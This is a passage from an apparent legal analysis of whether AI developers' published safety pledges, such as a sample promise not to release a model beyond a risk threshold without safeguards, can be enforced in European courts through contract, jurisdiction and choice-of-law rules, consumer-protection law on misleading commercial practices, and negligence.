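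The developer's best defence is disproportion, because three months' delay might cost it far more than the whole value of the hospital group's contract. Article 1221 compares that cost with the benefit to *the creditor*, so the group could not simply count everybody else's safety as part of its own benefit. An association acting for many customers would have a larger interest. The group's better reply is that only a debtor in good faith can rely on disproportion. Parliament added this requirement in 2018 so that nobody could deliberately break a contract and then plead the cost of keeping it. A developer that knows its model is beyond T and releases it anyway would struggle to meet this requirement.

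Even so, a judge would probably be reluctant to stop a worldwide release if a narrower order could protect the group. The group's contract entitles it to a service with certain safeguards, and the developer could respect that right by continuing to supply the older model to the group's hospitals. But if the contract plainly promised that no such model would be released to anyone, as the sample pledge's wording does, the order would have to cover the release itself.

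After 1 July, the group could ask the court to have the release reversed. Article 1222 allows a creditor, with the court's permission and at reasonable cost, to destroy what the debtor has done in breach. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, people will have copied them and performance will be impossible.

### Damages when nothing has gone wrong yet

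If the court refuses to stop the release, the hospital group can claim damages, but the model may not have harmed anyone. A court cannot easily put a monetary value on the risk of a catastrophe, and a company is not usually entitled to compensation for fearing one.

The group may still have ordinary commercial losses. If it paid more than the market rate because of the safeguards, it can claim the difference. If the breach made it reasonable to switch suppliers or add its own protections, it can claim those costs too. These sums are fairly easy to document, but they are small compared with what a developer might gain by releasing first. A consumer might recover part of a subscription fee, and a citizen with no contract would have nothing to claim.

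Under the old French article 1145, a debtor who did what it had promised not to do owed damages for the breach alone. The 2016 reform dropped this article, so a claimant now probably has to prove a loss or a missed gain. The 2025 statute added a civil penalty for businesses that deliberately commit a wrong for profit. According to the Ministère de la Justice, only the public prosecutor can request the penalty, and the wrong must have harmed a series of people. It would therefore not apply to a release that had harmed nobody.

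A customer with enough bargaining power can solve the problem in advance with a penalty clause. The hospital group could require the developer to pay, say, €1 million for every week that a model beyond T was available without S. Under § 339 BGB, a penalty for breaking a promise to refrain is due as soon as the debtor does the prohibited act, and the group would not have to prove loss.

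## Could a European court hear the case, and whose law would apply?

The hospital group's best arguments depend on German, French or Belgian law and on a European judge willing to hear them. Most frontier developers are American companies with Irish subsidiaries, so the group cannot take either for granted.

A court first decides whether it has jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. It then decides which country's law to apply, which may be a foreign law. If Anna lives in Munich and sues a Dublin bicycle shop, a Munich judge may be able to hear her claim but have to apply Irish law, probably with an expert's help. The EU's Brussels I regulation governs jurisdiction. Rome I determines which law applies to contractual obligations, and Rome II determines which applies to non-contractual ones, such as liability for an accident. Every member state except Denmark applies Rome I, so suing in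 Paris instead of Berlin will not normally change which law applies.

### Defendants inside and outside the EU

Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the current version of Brussels I, allows a claimant to sue a defendant in the member state where the defendant is domiciled. A company is domiciled where it has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. Anyone could therefore sue Mistral AI in France, or Anthropic's Irish subsidiary in Ireland.

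A claimant needs a special ground to sue an EU company in a member state other than its own. Article 7 allows contractual claims in the courts for the place of performance, and tort claims in the courts for the place where the harmful event "occurred or may occur". The phrase "may occur" covers harm that has not happened yet, which matters to a claimant who wants to act before a release.

A developer domiciled only in California falls under article 6 of Brussels I, which mostly leaves jurisdiction to the national law of each member state, and some of those laws favour claimants. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreigners in France, even over obligations incurred abroad, and article 6(2) extends this right to anyone domiciled in France. A French hospital could therefore probably sue the American parent in a French court. In Germany, § 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure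 gives jurisdiction to the courts of the place where the defendant has assets, although the Federal Court of Justice also requires a sufficient connection with Germany. A German hospital would have a reasonable chance of establishing jurisdiction there if the parent had assets in the country.

Consumers have the simplest route. Articles 17 and 18 let them sue the other party to their contract in their home courts, wherever that party is domiciled, if it directs its business to their country. A developer generally cannot remove this right in its terms of service, because under article 19 most agreements restricting it are valid only if made after the dispute has arisen.

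Article 21 likewise lets employees sue where they habitually work, even if their employer is outside the EU. In *ROI Land Investments* (2022), the EU Court of Justice extended this right to cover a company that was not the formal employer. A Canadian company had promised a man, in a separate letter, that it would be liable for its Swiss subsidiary's obligations to him, and he had signed his employment contract with the subsidiary on that basis. The court let him sue the Canadian company in Germany, where he had worked. An engineer in Paris could rely on this decision if the American parent had made her a promise before she joined its subsidiary. But a safety policy addressed to the whole world is much less closely connected to her employment contract than a guarantee of her salary.

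### When a one-sided promise counts as contractual

The phrase "matters relating to a contract" in Brussels I has a meaning independent of national law. A German judge therefore cannot refuse jurisdiction just because § 311(1) BGB requires a contract.

The leading definition comes from the Court of Justice's decision in *Fonderie Officine Meccaniche Tacconi SpA v Heinrich Wagner Sinto Maschinenfabrik GmbH (HWS)* (2002), which concerned a failed sale. Tacconi, an Italian foundry, had arranged to lease a moulding plant that a leasing company was going to buy from HWS, a German manufacturer. Tacconi sued in Perugia for 3 billion lire, alleging that HWS had refused without justification to sell the plant and relying on the Italian rule that people must negotiate in good faith. HWS argued that liability for breaking off negotiations was neither contract nor tort, which would have meant that only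 the German courts had jurisdiction.

The court classified the claim as a tort claim because, it held, a contractual matter requires an obligation "freely assumed by one party towards another". HWS had assumed no such obligation towards Tacconi, and any duty to negotiate honestly came from the law. But the court also said that the rule on contracts does not require a concluded contract, as long as there is an identifiable obligation. A promise that binds without acceptance could therefore count as contractual when deciding jurisdiction, whatever a national code calls it.

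Three years later, the Court of Justice dealt with such a promise in *Petra Engler v Janus Versand GmbH* (2005). Janus Versand, a German mail-order company, had written to Ms Engler in Austria, giving the impression that she would receive a prize if she returned a "payment notice". The letter came with a catalogue and an invitation to try the goods. She returned the notice and sued for the prize in Austria. The court treated her claim as contractual even though she had ordered nothing, because the company had written to her personally in the hope of making her a customer, and she had accepted its conditions and claimed the prize.

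Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed *Engler* in December 2005, in a case under § 661a BGB, the rule on prize notices. *German Federal Supreme Court affirms Jurisdiction based on Art. 5 Nr. 1* (2006) reports that the court accepted, on the basis of *Engler*, that voluntarily incurring a liability towards another person is enough for the contract rule to apply. In earlier cases, the court had left the classification open and relied on the rules for torts and consumers in the alternative.

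Neither of these claimants could use the special rules for consumers, which at that time covered only contracts for goods or services. The EU then adopted broader wording. Renate Ilsinger's case tested it. In August 2002, she received a letter at her home in St. Pölten, Austria, from Schlank & Schick, a mail-order company in Aachen, suggesting that she had won €20,000. She sent back the claim certificate and, still unpaid in December, sued in her local court under the Austrian counterpart of § 661a. The parties disagreed about whether she had also placed a trial order.

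In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 14 May 2009* (2009), the Court of Justice accepted that a consumer contract no longer needs obligations on both sides, so a consumer who merely accepts an offer can qualify. But the company must have made a firm offer and clearly expressed its intention to be bound, by declaring itself "unconditionally willing to pay" those who asked. Otherwise, Ms Ilsinger could use the consumer rules only if she had ordered something. The court left the judges in Vienna to decide whether the letter met this test, and added that a claim that failed it might still come under the broader rule on contractual matters, now in article 7.

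The sample pledge fits the first half of the *Tacconi* definition well, because nobody forced the developer to make it. The second half, which requires an obligation "towards another", is harder to meet. Ms Engler and Ms Ilsinger each received a letter addressed to her and returned a slip, but the developer has sent nobody a letter or a slip to return. A court could say that the developer assumed its obligation towards everyone it hoped to persuade, but that would go beyond the prize cases. The lack of a definite creditor therefore weakens both the argument for jurisdiction and the claim itself.

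A citizen who has only read the pledge cannot use the consumer rules, because *Ilsinger* still requires a contract. A subscriber has one, and can sue in his home courts by arguing that the pledge became part of it. He can also cite *Gabriel*, an earlier case that the Court of Justice summarised in *Ilsinger*. In *Gabriel*, a consumer ordered goods from a company that had promised him a prize. The court allowed him to claim the prize in his home courts because the prize notice was so closely linked to his order. A developer that uses its pledge to sell subscriptions creates a similar link, although a general policy page is less closely linked to a sale than a prize notice sent with a catalogue.

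### Where does a developer perform a promise not to release?

A business that establishes a contractual claim may still have to sue abroad, because Article 7(1) bases jurisdiction on the place of performance, and a promise to withhold a model has to be performed everywhere.

In *Besix* (2002), companies from Belgium and Germany had agreed to bid together for a project in Cameroon and not to join other bidders. The Court of Justice held that a promise not to do something has no single place of performance if it applies without geographical limit. The claimant therefore had to sue in the defendant's home courts.

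On that reasoning, a German hospital relying only on Mistral's published pledge would have to sue in France. If the pledge were a term of its service contract, the hospital could instead sue where the developer provides the service, under article 7(1)(b). For a hospital in Hamburg that is presumably Hamburg, although the location of an online service can be disputed. A promise not to release the model "in Germany" would also avoid the problem, because it would have a definite place of performance.

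### Does Rome I cover unilateral promises?

*Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I, applies to "contractual obligations" but does not define them. Under Recital 7, its scope should be consistent with that of Brussels I. An obligation that someone freely assumes towards another person should therefore be contractual under both regulations. The list of exclusions gives this reading some support, because it excludes obligations under cheques and other negotiable instruments, to the extent that the obligations arise from the instruments' negotiable character, but does not mention promises in general.

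There is a respectable counterargument that Rome I does not cover a freestanding promise to the public. Most of the regulation refers to a contract and its parties, and Article 11, on formalities, mentions unilateral acts only where they relate to an existing or contemplated contract.

Rome II fits a unilateral promise even less well than Rome I does. It covers torts, unjust enrichment, managing another person's affairs without authority, and conduct during negotiations. A demand that a developer keep its promise falls under none of these. Rome I is therefore probably the better fit, at least if the promise has an identifiable addressee.

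### Why Californian law might govern the pledge

If the parties have not chosen a law, article 4 determines which one applies. The law of the seller's country governs a sale of goods, and the law of the provider's country governs a contract for services. For other contracts, recital 19 refers to the country of the party that must carry out the "characteristic performance", the performance that gives the contract its character. When someone hires out a bicycle, this is the lending, not the payment. In a unilateral promise only one side has to perform, so there is little doubt about which performance is characteristic.

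The European Parliament and Council defined a company's habitual residence in article 19 as its place of central administration. There is an exception for contracts that a branch concludes or has to perform, but an office in Munich that merely sells subscriptions does not decide which models to release. If a company run from San Francisco publishes the sample pledge, a court in Ghent or Paris would therefore have to apply Californian law. (Rome I treats each American state as a separate country for this purpose.)

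This greatly reduces the practical value of the European doctrines on unilateral promises. Article 5.125 of the Belgian code, the provision most likely to help a claimant, would apply by default only to a developer run from Belgium. A claimant suing a Californian developer would still need to show consideration or reliance.

European claimants can also gain or lose when another country's law applies. A German hospital that sued Mistral on its pledge would not have to overcome § 311(1) BGB, because French law would govern the promise. A French hospital that sued a German developer would have to overcome it, even in a French court.

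Article 4(3) has an escape clause for cases that are "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. A claimant could invoke it if the developer had made a promise specifically to Belgian hospitals, in French and Dutch, about a service it offered only in Belgium. The sample pledge concerns a worldwide release that managers in California control, so it is no more closely connected with Belgium than with anywhere else. Under Recital 20, judges should also consider whether the pledge is very closely related to another contract, so the hospital group could argue that the pledge should follow the law of its service contract. With some developers, that would only replace Californian law with Irish law, which also requires consideration, although the hospital's fee could supply it.

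Article 3 would let the developer choose the governing law. A company that wanted to bind itself could write "Belgian law governs this commitment" in its safety framework. That sentence would also be strong evidence that the company intended to be bound, since a purely moral promise does not need a governing law.

### Ways back to the claimant's own law

Article 6 of Rome I applies the law of the consumer's home country if the company directs its business there and the contract results from that business. Under Recital 24, an accessible website is not enough without a contract, so the article helps subscribers but not people who have only read the pledge. The company may choose another law in its terms, but the consumer keeps the protection of any home-country rules that a contract cannot exclude.

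Those rules include the consumer law under which a digital service is judged partly by the trader's public statements, but probably not the doctrines of unilateral undertaking. French and Belgian law enforce such an undertaking because the promisor wanted to be bound, and a company can choose not to be. A consumer whose contract chooses Irish law might therefore keep his French remedies for a defective service but lose the argument under French law that the pledge was binding by itself.

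Article 8 protects employees in much the same way. The law of the place where they habitually work applies unless the contract chooses another, and that choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the law that would otherwise apply. The French decisions on employers' undertakings would therefore remain relevant to an engineer working in Paris, if her claim concerned an obligation of her employer.

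Under article 9, judges may take the more drastic step of applying an overriding mandatory rule, whatever law otherwise governs the contract. This is a rule that the judges' own country regards as crucial to its public interests. Recital 37 limits this step to exceptional circumstances. In its 2005 prize case, the German Federal Court of Justice treated § 661a as such a rule, under the German provision that preceded article 9. A foreign company that sent misleading prize notices to Germany therefore could not avoid paying by relying on the law of its own country.

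The decision is of little help to someone relying on a safety pledge, because § 661a creates a specific claim to stop a specific practice, and the German legislature has enacted nothing similar for safety pledges. The general provisions on unilateral undertakings in the French and Belgian codes are poor candidates too. They govern how private obligations arise, and a state hardly needs to impose such rules on foreign contracts to protect its political, social or economic order.

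A claimant can avoid Californian law more easily by not relying on the promise. For a claim that the developer misled people or carelessly caused harm, Rome II generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. For unfair competition, article 6 of Rome II applies the law of the country where the conduct affects competition or consumers' collective interests. So a German court would apply German law to a claim that a Californian company had misled consumers in Germany. The Court of Justice held in *Henkel* (2002) that an association's action to stop unlawful practices is also a tort matter under Brussels I, so an association could sue an EU company in the country where the harm might occur.

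The hospital group would gain less by claiming that the developer misled it during negotiations. Article 12 of Rome II applies the law of the contract under negotiation to such claims, so the law specified in the developer's terms would again apply.

Tort claims against multinational groups also face difficulties, and Peters, Gless and colleagues (2023), in *Business and Human Rights*, single out attribution, which means deciding whose conduct the law should hold responsible. Attribution should be easier for a safety pledge than for abuses at a distant supplier, because the parent company itself usually wrote the pledge and decides on the release.

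### Five developers and their terms

The split between parent and subsidiary causes more trouble for contract claims. European customers of the American developers usually deal with an Irish company, while the parent publishes the safety framework. A customer can easily sue the Irish company in Europe, but that company can argue that it promised nothing about releases. If the customer instead sues the parent, which did make the promise, the parent can argue that it has no contract with the customer.

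Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a hospital in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) contracts with Anthropic Ireland. Irish law governs the terms, and a single arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes. The parties must first spend 45 days trying to settle, which is too long if the release is a week away. However, the terms allow either side to seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions, and require any court proceedings to be brought in Ireland. The hospital would therefore normally have to ask a judge in Dublin, rather than one in Berlin or Paris, to stop the release.

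The hospital would also have trouble showing that the pledge was part of the agreement. The clause listing the documents that make up the agreement includes the usage policy and the price list, but not the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If the hospital argued instead that its claim arose from the pledge alone, it might avoid the arbitration clause, but it could no longer rely on the contract that made its claim plausible.

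Consumers have more options. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (September 2025) choose Irish law and the Irish courts but let European consumers sue in their local courts "based on your local laws". The terms also choose Irish law for non-contractual disputes, but that choice is unlikely to bind a consumer, because article 14 of Rome II allows consumers to agree to it only after the event that caused the damage.

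OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are more generous to consumers, applying the law of the user's country of residence and referring disputes to local courts. They also state that anyone who uses the service forms a contract, so users of the free version have one too. A Belgian user could therefore rely on all of Belgian contract law, including article 5.125, against OpenAI Ireland. But the choice-of-law clause governs "these Terms", so the user would have to show that the pledge is part of them or that OpenAI Ireland made its own promise. For business use, the same terms choose Californian law and the courts of San Francisco. Larger customers have a separate agreement, which includes OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). The addendum names OpenAI Ireland as the contracting company for customers in the European Economic Area.

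The applicable law is less clear for Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A court might apply English law if it regarded DeepMind as the promisor, or Californian law if it regarded Google itself as the promisor.

The table compares these three with Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer from Heidelberg whose models are not at the frontier. For Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, it shows the default law, which a business contract may replace.

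| Developer | Company that deals with European customers | Law and courts for customers | Law of the bare pledge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic Ireland | Businesses: Irish law, arbitration in Dublin. Consumers: Irish law, with local courts and local protection | California | Pledge needs consideration or reliance; consumers can bring contract claims at home |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Ireland | Consumers: local law and courts. Business use under the same terms: Californian law, San Francisco courts | California | Same for the bare pledge; consumers can use all of their own contract law if the pledge is a term |
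| Google | Google Ireland, for consumers | Consumers: local courts and at least local protection | England or California | Pledge needs consideration, or reliance if Californian law applies |
| Mistral AI | Mistral AI, France | French law and courts by default; consumers can sue at home | France | French court can hear the case; a unilateral undertaking is arguable |
| Aleph Alpha | Aleph Alpha, Germany | German law and courts by default; consumers can sue at home | Germany | German court can hear the case, but § 311(1) BGB defeats the bare pledge |

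Of the five, only Mistral is a realistic test case for whether a pledge binds without acceptance. It signed the Seoul commitments, it is domiciled in France, and French law would govern its promise. A claimant would still have to prove that Mistral intended to be bound, and to whom.

### Enforcing the judgment in the United States

A claimant who wins against an American parent should look first for the parent's European assets. Member states enforce each other's civil judgments without a separate approval procedure, so the claimant can use a French judgment against the parent's property in Ireland. That property includes the parent's shares in an Irish subsidiary, but not the money in the subsidiary's bank account.

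The United States has signed but not ratified the Hague conventions of 2005 and 2019 on foreign judgments, so a claimant there depends mainly on state law. Under a California statute, the state's courts generally recognise final foreign money judgments. They must refuse if the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction over the defendant, and may refuse if the judgment conflicts with public policy. A claimant who sued the developer in France relying only on article 14 of the French code would therefore risk winning a judgment that could not be enforced in California. The claimant would be safer showing that the developer had done the relevant business through a French office, or had defended the case without contesting jurisdiction.

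The statute does not cover an order to withhold a model. A Californian judge could still enforce one out of comity, or respect for foreign courts, but has no duty to do so and would probably hesitate to block an American company's release at home. A dispute involving Yahoo shows how uncertain this area is. In 2000, a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to prevent people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its site, or pay a daily penalty. Yahoo sued in California, where a federal judge declared the order unenforceable because it conflicted with freedom of speech. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's lawsuit in 2006, but the judges in the majority disagreed about why, so the decision settled little about foreign injunctions.

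Money owed for disobeying the order may be easier to collect, depending on who receives it. California's statute excludes fines and other penalties, but in *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016) a federal appeals court held that a French *astreinte* of €2 million was not a penalty in this sense, because it went to the private claimant and served his interests rather than the public's. A hospital that obtained an *astreinte* against a developer could cite that decision. A Californian court would more likely treat a German fine as a penalty, because the fine goes to the state.

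Arbitration awards are easier to enforce in the United States than foreign court judgments, because the United States belongs to the New York Convention, which obliges its courts to enforce most foreign awards. But an award under Anthropic's commercial terms would ordinarily bind only Anthropic Ireland, so the hospital would need a further argument to bind the parent company.

Someone who mainly wants to keep a dangerous model away from European users may not need an American court. A European judge could prohibit the developer from offering the model in the EU and back the order with a penalty large enough to threaten its European revenue. The developer could still release the model in the United States, even though the sample pledge forbids that too.

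## Can a broken pledge lead to liability without being a binding promise?

A claimant who stops arguing that the sample pledge is a binding promise can no longer demand that the developer keep it. But she no longer has to prove that the developer intended to be bound, or to whom, and she can usually avoid Californian law. Instead, she has to prove that the developer misled people or carelessly caused harm.

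Suppose Anna buys a bicycle from a shop with a sign that reads "We test every frame", but the shop tests none. The sign is untrue whether or not it is a promise, and a consumer association could ask a court to order the shop to take it down. If the frame breaks and Anna is hurt, she can claim that the shop was careless. Neither claim would oblige the shop to start testing frames.

### When breaking a code of conduct is misleading

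The main EU law on untrue signs is the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. France has put its rules into the Consumer Code and Germany into the Act against Unfair Competition. Article 6(2)(b) deals with traders who break their own codes. It treats a practice as misleading if the trader does not comply with commitments in a code of conduct by which it "has undertaken to be bound", and

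- the commitment is not aspirational but firm, and someone can verify it,
- the trader indicates in a commercial practice that the code binds it, and
- the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that he would not otherwise have taken.

It is unclear whether a safety framework that one company writes for itself is a "code of conduct". The European Union defines the term in article 2(f) as an agreement or set of rules that governs the behaviour of "traders who undertake to be bound", which suggests a text shared by several companies. But one company can write a set of rules, and article 2(g) allows a code's owner to be "a trader or group of traders". Chiari (2017), writing on corporate social responsibility, groups companies that advertise their own codes with companies that advertise having signed somebody else's. Counting a company's own code seems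 the better reading, since both kinds can mislead consumers equally well.

A claimant could avoid the dispute by relying on the Seoul commitments, which many companies accepted together. California's requirement that large developers publish a framework does not take that framework outside the definition in Article 2(f), which excludes only rules that a member state's law imposes.

The words "undertaken to be bound" can hardly require an enforceable promise, even if they seem to raise the question of legal intention again. The provision would otherwise add little to contract law. Pavillon (2012), in *The Interplay Between the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Codes of Conduct*, notes that the trader need not have signed up to the code. A developer that tells customers it follows its safety framework has probably undertaken to be bound in this sense.

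The sample pledge meets the firmness requirement, since "we will not release" leaves the developer little room to change its mind. Pavillon warns that the line between firm and aspirational commitments is blurred, and many sentences in real frameworks fall close to it. The pledge is also verifiable if the developer has defined T and S precisely.

Article 12 helps a claimant who cannot see the developer's test results. It requires member states to let courts require a trader to provide evidence that its factual claims are accurate and treat the claims as inaccurate if the trader provides too little or none. A developer that advertised that its model was below T could therefore lose by refusing to show its tests.

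Some in the advertising industry thought these rules punished companies for joining codes. Pavillon explains that complying with a code gives a trader no immunity, while signing up to one exposes it to an additional claim if it breaks the code, even by mistake. A developer with a strict safety policy is likewise more exposed than a rival that has published nothing. The objection is fair, but the developer can avoid this added exposure without weakening its policy if it does not use the policy to sell subscriptions.

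### The general ban on misleading statements

A claimant who cannot show that the framework is a code can turn to article 6(1), which covers any commercial practice that contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer. The deception must concern one of several listed subjects, including the product's risks, the results of tests on it and "the extent of the trader's commitments". It must also be likely to affect a purchasing decision, as under the provision on codes. Article 7 also covers misleading omissions, where a trader hides information the consumer needs or presents it unclearly.

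The ban covers chatbots because the current definition of a product, in the text consolidated by the European Union (2026), expressly includes digital services and digital content. Article 5(3) allows exaggerated claims that nobody takes literally, but the sample pledge is too specific to qualify.

The most important limit is that a commercial practice must, by definition, be "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers". Recital 7 excludes, for example, annual reports and other communications aimed at investors. A developer would argue that it writes its safety framework for governments, researchers and its own staff. Whether that defence works depends largely on where the developer has repeated the pledge, as a recent French judgment about an oil company illustrates.

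### TotalEnergies and its "ambition"

In May 2021 the oil group Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and launched a large publicity campaign. In March 2022 Greenpeace France, Notre Affaire à Tous and Les Amis de la Terre France sued the parent company and its French electricity and gas subsidiary. They objected to claims that the group had an "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and would be a major player in the energy transition, and to claims about the benefits of fossil gas and biofuels.

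The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025), a court of first instance, examined 44 communications one by one in its judgment of 23 October 2025 and found three of them misleading.

| Communications | Number | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality, on the subsidiary's sales website | 3 | Misleading |
| Carbon neutrality, in corporate news, summaries of climate reports and replies to critics | 9 | Not commercial practices |
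| Carbon neutrality, but without the disputed claims | 18 | No need to decide |
| Fossil gas | 10 | Six lacked the disputed claims; four had no direct link to consumer sales |
| Biofuels | 4 | No direct link to consumer sales |

The court accepted that a message on the parent company's corporate website could be a commercial practice, even though the site sold nothing. But it regarded the group's manifesto there as information about the company, because it appeared beside investment charts, an explanation of the new logo and a link to the climate report. It took the same view of a Facebook post defending two oil projects in East Africa, because the group was answering its critics.

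The three misleading messages used similar words to sell energy. One announced the new name to customers and led to offers such as green electricity for charging a car at home. Another appeared on a page titled "The 5 good reasons to choose us", which invited readers to subscribe by telephone. The third was in a section on why to choose the company, under a button marked "Our commitments", and was still online in October 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025), a law firm's commentary, observes that commercial and institutional communication are not strictly separate.

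TotalEnergies argued that an ambition is only a wish and that the law, which also carries criminal penalties, covers only commitments. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris replied that "ambition" and "commitment" mean the same thing to a consumer. Whichever word it used, the group had told people that it was already taking a course that was good for the environment.

TotalEnergies also argued that carbon neutrality has no single definition for private businesses, and that independent experts had checked its plan. The court declined to decide whether the plan was sound. It considered what customers would understand, and held that they would think of the Paris Agreement and the scientific work behind it, which calls for less fossil fuel production. TotalEnergies had not told them that it had its own scenario, under which it would keep investing in oil and gas. Customers could therefore believe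 they were following the scientists' advice by buying its energy.

The court then considered whether the claims affected anyone's purchases. TotalEnergies produced a survey in which French consumers named price as the decisive factor. The court accepted that price still guides consumers but thought environmental qualities increasingly matter to them, and it found that the claims had distorted their decisions. It did not require the associations to produce a customer who had switched supplier because of the claims.

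The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris ordered the companies to remove the one message still online within a month of formal service of the judgment, or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, for up to 180 days. They also had to put a link to the operative part of the judgment on the home page of the sales site for 180 days. Each association received €8,000, and the three together received €15,000 for costs. The judges refused to require a prescribed climate warning in future advertising. Nobody had asked them to order TotalEnergies to become carbon neutral.

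TotalEnergies (2025) announced the next day that it would not appeal and would replace the three paragraphs with a factual description of its achievements. It also stated that the court had not condemned any "advertising". This is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which calls the three messages advertising. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial*, the judgment was the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy. In June 2026 consumer organisations filed new complaints about misleading practices against TotalEnergies, Engie, Shell and Eni Plenitude (franceinfo, *Greenwashing*, 2026).

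### Samsung and Lidl

Claims about how companies treat workers are a closer comparison for AI safety than environmental claims, because legislators have given environmental claims unusual attention. Samsung published ethical commitments on its website about labour rights in its own and its suppliers' factories. Two French associations, Sherpa and ActionAid France, filed a criminal complaint alleging that children had worked in some of the factories in Asia and that other workers faced excessive hours and dangerous conditions. In April 2019, an investigating judge in Paris indicted Samsung's French subsidiary for misleading commercial practices.

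The judge evidently thought that ethical commitments could be commercial practices, but no trial court considered whether Samsung's were. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled the associations' claim inadmissible, which also ended the indictment. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to get such a claim heard than of what the law requires. The associations that sued TotalEnergies had official approval as defenders of the environment, which a new AI safety association would lack.

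In Germany, the consumer association of Hamburg sued the supermarket chain Lidl in April 2010. Lidl had advertised that it stood for fair working conditions around the world, and had pointed to its membership of a business initiative with a code on the subject. The association relied on accounts of long hours and penalties for mistakes from workers at Lidl's suppliers in Bangladesh. Lidl agreed within weeks to stop making the claims, so no court ruled on whether they were misleading.

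The claimants quickly got what this branch of law can give them. But Lidl's undertaking concerned only its advertising, and the company did not have to improve conditions in any factory. Campaigners may still think such a case worthwhile because it brings publicity, and because a company that can no longer advertise a good record without having one has a reason to improve its record.

### The sample pledge on a sales page

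The developer in the earlier example published the pledge on 1 March, learned on 10 June that a model had crossed T, and released the model on 1 July without S. Suppose the developer had also put the pledge on its chatbot's subscription page, under "Why choose us", and left both texts online.

The copy of the pledge on the subscription page resembles TotalEnergies' five good reasons and is very probably a commercial practice. Because the copy in the framework resembles the manifesto on the corporate site, a court following the Paris judgment would probably hold that the directive did not apply if the developer had published the pledge only in the framework. A link from the subscription page might be enough to make the directive apply, particularly if the text around the link invited customers to rely on the framework.

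The pledge was misleading from the start, on 1 March, only if the developer already had other plans or had left out something that customers needed to know. Breaking it in July does not alone make it false in March, because people may sincerely promise things that they later fail to do. But once the developer had decided to release the model without S, every new subscriber read a false statement on the sales page about the extent of the developer's commitments. Existing subscribers matter too, because under the directive a decision to keep a product is a transactional decision.

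If the framework is a code, Article 6(2)(b) offers a simpler argument because it makes the breach itself part of the misleading practice. The claimant would not need to find out when the developer changed its mind.

The omission claim in *TotalEnergies* also suggests a risk for developers that have not broken a pledge. TotalEnergies advertised a goal without mentioning its own scenario for reaching it. A developer would be in a similar position if its sales page repeated the promise but left out the framework's exception for competitors' conduct. The same is true, to a lesser degree, if the page leaves out a revision clause that appears only in the framework. Courts must take account of limited space, but a web page has room to mention both terms.

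Cautious wording protects a developer less on a sales page than in the framework. "We aspire to" would defeat a claim under article 6(2)(b), which excludes aspirations, but the Paris court treated "ambition" as a commitment under the general ban. A developer is in a better position if it tells readers how far its commitment goes, as Anthropic does when it writes that it cannot by itself commit to some of its goals.

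The developer's best defence is that customers do not care about the pledge. It might produce a survey in which subscribers rank price and quality first and hardly mention catastrophic risk. The Paris judges rejected a similar defence, but they could point to EU legislation on helping consumers make greener choices. A court has no equivalent legislation to support a finding that people choose a chatbot for its developer's release policy. The claim against the developer would be stronger if its marketing presented safety as a reason to subscribe, since companies do not usually pay to advertise qualities that they believe buyers ignore.

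*Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) made the EU's rules on claims about future environmental performance much stricter. A trader may now make such a claim only with clear and verifiable commitments, a detailed implementation plan with measurable targets, and regular progress checks by an independent expert. The new rules have applied since 27 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Objective of the directive*.

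That test would be demanding and quite suitable for a safety pledge, but it covers only environmental claims, and a court could not simply extend it. But the amendments also added "social characteristics" to the product qualities about which traders must not mislead, and recital 3 mentions ethical commitments, with animal welfare as the example. A claimant could argue that responsible development is a social characteristic of a chatbot.

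### What a court could order for a misleading pledge

Article 11 requires that courts or authorities be able to stop an unfair practice, or prohibit an imminent one, without proof of loss or fault. It also requires an accelerated procedure. Competitors may be among those with a legitimate interest in suing, so a rival that kept its own pledge could take action without showing that the developer had promised it anything. The hospital group is not a consumer, but the European Union left countries free to regulate practices between businesses, and France and Germany both prohibit misleading statements to business customers.

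These are considerable advantages over a claim for breach of promise. But a court prohibits only the misleading practice, and the developer can end that by deleting the pledge. Suppose a court learned on 24 June that the developer was about to release the model. It could forbid the developer to offer the model to consumers while telling them that it would never do so. The developer could comply by editing the page that evening, then release the model as planned.

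*The regulation of market communication and market behaviour* goes further, arguing that courts could interpret corporate social responsibility as legally binding under EU consumer law, with remedies for consumers. This is right in a weak sense, because a company that advertises its commitments must either follow them or stop advertising them. The claim is too strong if "binding" means that a consumer can insist on performance. Article 3(2) leaves contract law unchanged, so a court still needs a rule of contract law to enforce the promise.

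Under a 2019 amendment to the directive, in effect since May 2022, member states must give deceived subscribers and other harmed consumers access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. The sums are small unless many people claim together. Fines and publicity are a greater deterrent, but they also punish the deception rather than the broken pledge.

### Carelessness and a company's own rules

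Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code require a person who causes damage through fault, including carelessness, to repair it. Germany's § 823(1) BGB is narrower. It protects life, health, property and a few other interests, but generally does not cover purely financial loss. In a negligence case under either rule, a court has to decide how much care the defendant should have taken, and a voluntary standard can help it decide.

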